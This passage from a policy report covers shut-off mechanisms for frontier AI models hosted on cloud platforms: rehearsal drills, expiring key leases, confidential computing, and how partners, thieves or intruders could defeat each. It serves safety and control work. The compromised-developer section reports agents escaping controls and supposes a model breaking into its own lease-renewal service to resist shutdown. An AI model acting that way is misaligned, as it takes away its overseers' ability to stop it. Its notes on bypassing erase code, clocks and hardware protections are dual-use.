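Companies would have to rehearse the procedure to find out whether it works. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised exercises for safety emergencies, including ones that required restricting access to a model. These exercises covered Anthropic's internal procedures, so they would not have tested how quickly AWS responds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the policy, also found its descriptions of what Anthropic would do too generic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, leading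 developers have been running scenarios of a runaway AI, but it isn't known whether their cloud partners take part.

A useful drill would withdraw a real but little-used model from every cloud, without warning the people on duty, and record separately how long notice, decision and rollout take. The companies should sometimes send a forged request as well, because genuine requests can't reveal whether a cloud would stop a model for anyone who sends a convincing email.

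Cloud providers would want protection from the costs of a stop. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions in service contracts, so that an uptime guarantee doesn't push a company to restore a dangerous model, and agreed fallbacks for customers whose work affects people's safety. They also suggest that companies pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Such a fund could pay AWS for sales lost to a stop that turned out to be unnecessary, which would make it easier for AWS to promise to comply with a stop before disputing it.

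### Key leases

Under the procedure, the model keeps running if nobody acts. A key lease reverses this, so that the model stops unless the developer keeps renewing its permission. It would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them. The cloud can store and copy the encrypted file but can't run it.
2. The developer operates a key service, a system that holds the decryption key and releases it only to servers that meet the developer's rules.
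3. When a cloud server needs to run the model, it contacts the key service, which checks the server's identity and sends the key with a lease that expires after a set time.
4. The server decrypts the weights, loads them into the memory of its chips and starts answering customers.
5. Well before the lease expires, the server requests a renewal.
6. If the lease expires without a renewal, the server's software stops answering and erases the key and the decrypted weights from memory.

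The developer stops the model by refusing renewals. It can do this for one model, region or cloud, or for all of them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, covers the encrypted weights and the key service in detail. But its design includes no expiry, so a server that had already loaded the weights could keep using them. The published proposal closest to the full lease is a licence for chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a digital key that unlocks a chip for a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that people could carry such licences to isolated sites on physical media. A lease could therefore work on a classified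 network with no outside connection, if the military accepted it and each lease lasted long enough for someone to deliver the next.

The length of the lease determines how fast the model stops. If a lease lasts *L* and each server renews every *L*/2, a server that the developer cuts off will have last renewed within the previous *L*/2. Its lease therefore has between *L*/2 and *L* left, so every server stops within *L* of being cut off.

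The same rule applies when the key service breaks down by accident. A server that was just about to renew has only *L*/2 left, so healthy servers begin to stop once the outage lasts longer than that. If the servers' renewal times are evenly spread and each server keeps trying until the service returns, the share that has stopped after an outage of length *D* is

share stopped = 2*D*/*L* − 1, for *D* between *L*/2 and *L*.

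The share is zero for shorter outages and 100% for longer ones. The table works this out for two lease lengths, as an illustration.

| | Lease of 1 hour | Lease of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Servers renew every | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
| Servers stop after a deliberate cut-off | 30 to 60 minutes later | 12 to 24 hours later |
| Longest outage that stops no healthy server | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
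| Effect of a 45-minute outage | Half the servers stop | None |
| Effect of an 18-hour outage | All servers stop | Half the servers stop |

A 24-hour lease would be too slow for most emergencies. In June, Anthropic's own API stopped less than five hours after the government's order, without a lease. A one-hour lease would be fast enough to be useful, but a 45-minute fault at Anthropic would take down half of Claude's capacity on every cloud that used it.

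Renewing leases more often lets servers keep running through longer outages of the key service. If servers with a one-hour lease renew every five minutes, each always has at least 55 minutes left, so the service can be down for 55 minutes before any server stops. A deliberate stop still takes at most an hour. For 10,000 servers, this means about 33 renewals a second, which is a small load. But the developer can't make the tolerated outage longer than the lease, because a server can't distinguish a broken key service from a deliberate refusal to renew.

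The developer could also send every server a signed message to stop immediately. The lease would then matter only for servers that missed or ignored the message, so it could last longer, perhaps six hours. This would probably suit a cloud provider better than a one-hour lease, since most stops would be fast and a short fault at the developer would not affect customers.

AWS already offers ordinary customers a related option, which lets a company keep its encryption keys in a system outside AWS and cut off access by disconnecting that system. AWS warns that for most customers the greater risk of outages and delays will outweigh the security benefit. A cloud's engineers would reasonably raise the same objection to a key lease.

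Where the key service sits also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- **The cloud's own key-management service.** This is the most convenient, but the cloud has physical and network access to it and could bypass the developer's rules.
- **A machine that belongs to the developer.** The cloud can't change the rules, but the developer has to build a secure service and protect the connection to it.
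- **The protected hardware that runs the model.** The key never leaves that hardware, which gives the best protection against theft.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic were mainly concerned with theft, and for the most dangerous models they point to guidance from the research organization RAND that effectively requires the third option. The second option is better for stopping a model, because under the third the key is already inside the cloud's hardware and the developer can't withhold it. A developer could combine the two by keeping the decryption key in the protected hardware and running a separate service that only signs short-lived permissions to continue. An attacker who broke into that service could keep a model running or stop it, but couldn't decrypt the weights.

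Separating lease renewal from the key service would also resolve a conflict with another of the paper's recommendations. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, which gives attackers less time to reach it. A service that renews leases every few minutes must stay online, but it doesn't need to hold the decryption key.

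Leases also make it easier to delete the weights. If the developer destroys every copy of the decryption key, the encrypted copies on the cloud's disks and in its backups become unreadable, and nobody has to find them all. But this works only if no one has saved the key or the decrypted weights, and a lease alone can't ensure that. Once a server has loaded the model, an administrator with full control of the machine could copy the weights from memory or disable the code that erases them.

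### Adding confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to keep a cloud's staff from reading a model's weights by ordinary administrative means, even though the cloud still owns and operates the machine. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the protection is designed to hold even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

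The developer needs to know that a server really is running in this way before it releases the key. The server proves it through remote attestation. In the scheme that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, with one addition from NVIDIA, the steps are:

1. As the server starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of each piece of software, from the startup code to the program that loads the model. Changing even one character of the software changes its fingerprint.
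2. The key service sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old proof.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints, the random number and a newly created public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that the developer has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the new public key. Only the isolated environment can decrypt it.

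NVIDIA's specification *Required Capabilities* requires the random number. It also requires the system to fail closed, so a server without valid proof gets no key.

Attestation proves that genuine hardware was running a particular program at the time of the check, but not that the program is free of faults or that no other copy of the weights exists. The companies also have to agree that the approved program works as they expect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that each side audit the source code and, where possible, build the program independently to confirm that the result is identical.

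Combining attestation with a lease makes it much harder for a cloud to keep a model running after its lease expires. The approved program would contain the code that erases the weights at that point. If AWS removed that code, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* states more generally that changing the protected software can change the decision to release a key. The program would also need a clock that the cloud can't turn back, because otherwise the cloud could prevent the lease from expiring.

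The developer would also get better evidence that the model had stopped. Its own records would show when the last lease expired, after which no approved server could still be running the model. Test requests to a few regions can't establish that every approved server has stopped. The key service handles only keys and fingerprints, so the developer wouldn't see customers' prompts.

The hardware has several known weaknesses:

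- **Physical attacks and side channels.** Someone with access to the machine may be able to extract secrets from the chips directly or infer them from timing or power use. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists both among the things that its design doesn't stop.
- **Faults in the protected program.** An attacker who finds a bug in the program that loads the weights may be able to make it leak them. If the developer forgets to remove an old, faulty version from the approved list, an attacker can start that version on purpose.
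- **Forged proofs.** If someone steals the secret key that the hardware uses for signing, a false attestation looks genuine.
- **The people who set the rules.** An administrator who can edit the key service's policy can release the weights to any program.

Physical attacks matter most here, because the cloud has the machines in its own buildings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that users still have to trust the cloud to protect the hardware physically. Some research systems require even more trust. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents a method for confidential inference that works only if the cloud follows the agreed protocol, and argues that commercial incentives make this likely. That assumption is reasonable for protecting prompts from curious staff, but the method isn't much use against a cloud that has decided to ignore a stop.

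Speed is a smaller obstacle than hardware support. The survey reports that encrypting the connection between processor and AI chip slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and had almost no effect on one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's H100 chips have confidential computing built in, but for chips without it the developer has to extend the processor's protection to the chip, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is "not airtight". A developer whose models run on several kinds of chip would have to solve this for each kind.

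Companies already sell parts of the design. AWS, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing. Microsoft has a confidential inference service on Azure with a public list of approved models and software, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The AI developer Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which runs Cohere's models in confidential virtual machines. A separate service run by Intel checks the attestation, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. These products are mainly meant to assure customers that nobody can read their prompts, and none of the public descriptions includes a lease that lets the developer stop the model.

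More confidential AI services may launch soon. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing for key AI components fourth in importance. The blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch confidential services by mid-2027. If they build these services to protect customers' privacy, adding a lease would take comparatively little extra engineering, though persuading the clouds to accept it would probably be harder.

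### Slow partners, unwilling partners, thieves and intruders

**A slow partner** is the easiest case. If AWS agrees that a model should stop but its engineer misses the call, the model keeps running under the procedure until someone there responds. Under either kind of lease, it stops within *L* even if nobody at AWS acts.

The designs differ more clearly when **a cloud is unwilling to cooperate**. A cloud can refuse to follow the procedure by doing nothing, and the developer then has to go to court. To defeat a plain lease, the cloud's engineers would have to deliberately copy the weights or alter the software, probably in breach of contract and perhaps of trade-secret law. Some might refuse or leave evidence. With confidential computing, they would also have to break the hardware's protection, and they might need to prepare before the dispute began.

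In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argues that a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft with a senior executive's support could extract Claude's weights from machines in its own data centers. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three would consider it worthwhile to try to steal a competitor's weights within a year. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies its required protections in every cloud environment. Another Anthropic employee doubted that executives would approve such a theft and said that Anthropic's policy did not cover the scenario. Secretly stealing weights would also be a much more extreme step than declining to switch off a model that customers are using, so even if Habryka's estimate is right, the chance that a cloud would resist a stop is probably higher.

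None of the three designs can stop a stolen copy if the thief has the decrypted weights and suitable chips. Encryption helps only if the thief takes the encrypted file. Even then, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief could store the file until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes binding weights to particular devices so that a copy won't run elsewhere, but this also works only while the weights stay encrypted outside the protected hardware.

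Licences on the chips could stop a stolen copy of a model from running, because they control the hardware it runs on. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that won't work without valid authorization. Existing versions of this mechanism would need stronger protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to build it into all leading AI chips. A thief could still use older chips that lack it.

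**A compromised developer** is the hardest case because all three designs treat the developer's instructions as genuine. An intruder at Anthropic might switch Claude off everywhere to cause chaos, or keep renewing leases while Anthropic's staff tried to stop the model. The intruder could also be an AI agent. OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together in the Hugging Face attack, so a model that resisted shutdown might try to get into the system that renews its own lease.

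Confidential computing makes little difference here. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker who takes over the administrator account for a developer's keys on AWS could decrypt the weights with one edit to the key service's rules. The plain procedure is safer in one respect than software that checks only a signature, because an AWS engineer can question a strange request before acting on it.

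| | Agreed procedure | Key lease | Key lease with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow partner | Faster, but someone still has to act | Stops within *L* | Stops within *L* |
| Unwilling partner | Depends on contract and courts | Stops unless staff tamper with software or copy weights | Stops unless staff also defeat the hardware |
| Stolen encrypted copy | No encryption by default | Unusable without the key | Unusable without the key, which is harder to steal |
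| Stolen decrypted copy | No effect | No effect | No effect, but such a theft is less likely |
| Compromised developer | Partner may notice a false request | Intruder may stop the model or keep it running | Same, unless others share control of the lease |

### One switch is also one target

The main objection to a stop that works on every cloud is that it would create a single point of failure. At present, an attacker who wanted to take Claude offline everywhere would have to deceive or break into several companies. If every cloud depended on one key service, a single break-in, fault or court order could take Claude offline everywhere. Hospitals and software companies that bought Claude through two clouds to protect themselves against failures would still depend on one system at Anthropic.

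Running copies of the key service in several places reduces the danger of accidental failure. It protects less against an attacker who can change the rules for all the copies, and it creates more places where someone could steal a key. The separate permission service would also reduce the risk of theft, because its copies wouldn't need to contain the decryption key.

Another reply is to share authority, so that no single person or account can trigger a stop. Suppose three people can each approve one. As an illustration, let each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a stop when the alarm is false, and a 10% chance of being asleep or unconvinced when the emergency is real. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many approvals the rule requires:

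| Approvals required | Chance that a false alarm stops the model | Chance that a real emergency doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three people to agree to a stop is sensible if a false alarm and a missed stop are equally bad. If the model might help someone start a pandemic, a developer would accept more false alarms and let one person act. In Toyota's factories, any worker can pull the "Andon cord" to halt the production line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this as a model for AI. The figures are too optimistic if one forged report could fool all three people at once, so at least one of them should work for a different organization and look at the evidence separately.

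A cloud provider is an obvious candidate, and it can stop the model on its own machines in any case. Cohere's *Security Model* notes that whoever operates the infrastructure can still stop or restart the protected environment, and NVIDIA says the operator can power off the machine. Engineers usually count this as a limit of confidential computing, but it means AWS could still shut the model down on Bedrock if an intruder took over Anthropic's key service and kept renewing the leases.

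Stopping a model in stages would limit the damage from a mistake. A developer could first suspend new and unverified accounts, then everyone except a list of approved customers, and finally those customers too. It could also use separate keys for older models, so that hospitals could fall back on an unaffected one. An even narrower stop may be enough for an agent that misbehaves in one company's systems. According to Scribner, the software company MuleSoft sells a control that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account.

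But a staged stop gives an attacker time, and attackers can exploit the exceptions. In another fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers leaving its approved customers connected while it repairs a model, but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack. A developer that doesn't yet understand a serious fault would be wise to cut off every customer and restore the trusted ones later.

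Restoring access should take more approvals than stopping it, because a wrongful restart may do irreversible harm, while reversing a wrongful stop quickly usually limits the harm. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. To continue one of its trials, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Similarly, one authorized person could stop renewals of a key lease, but restarting them would require two or three.
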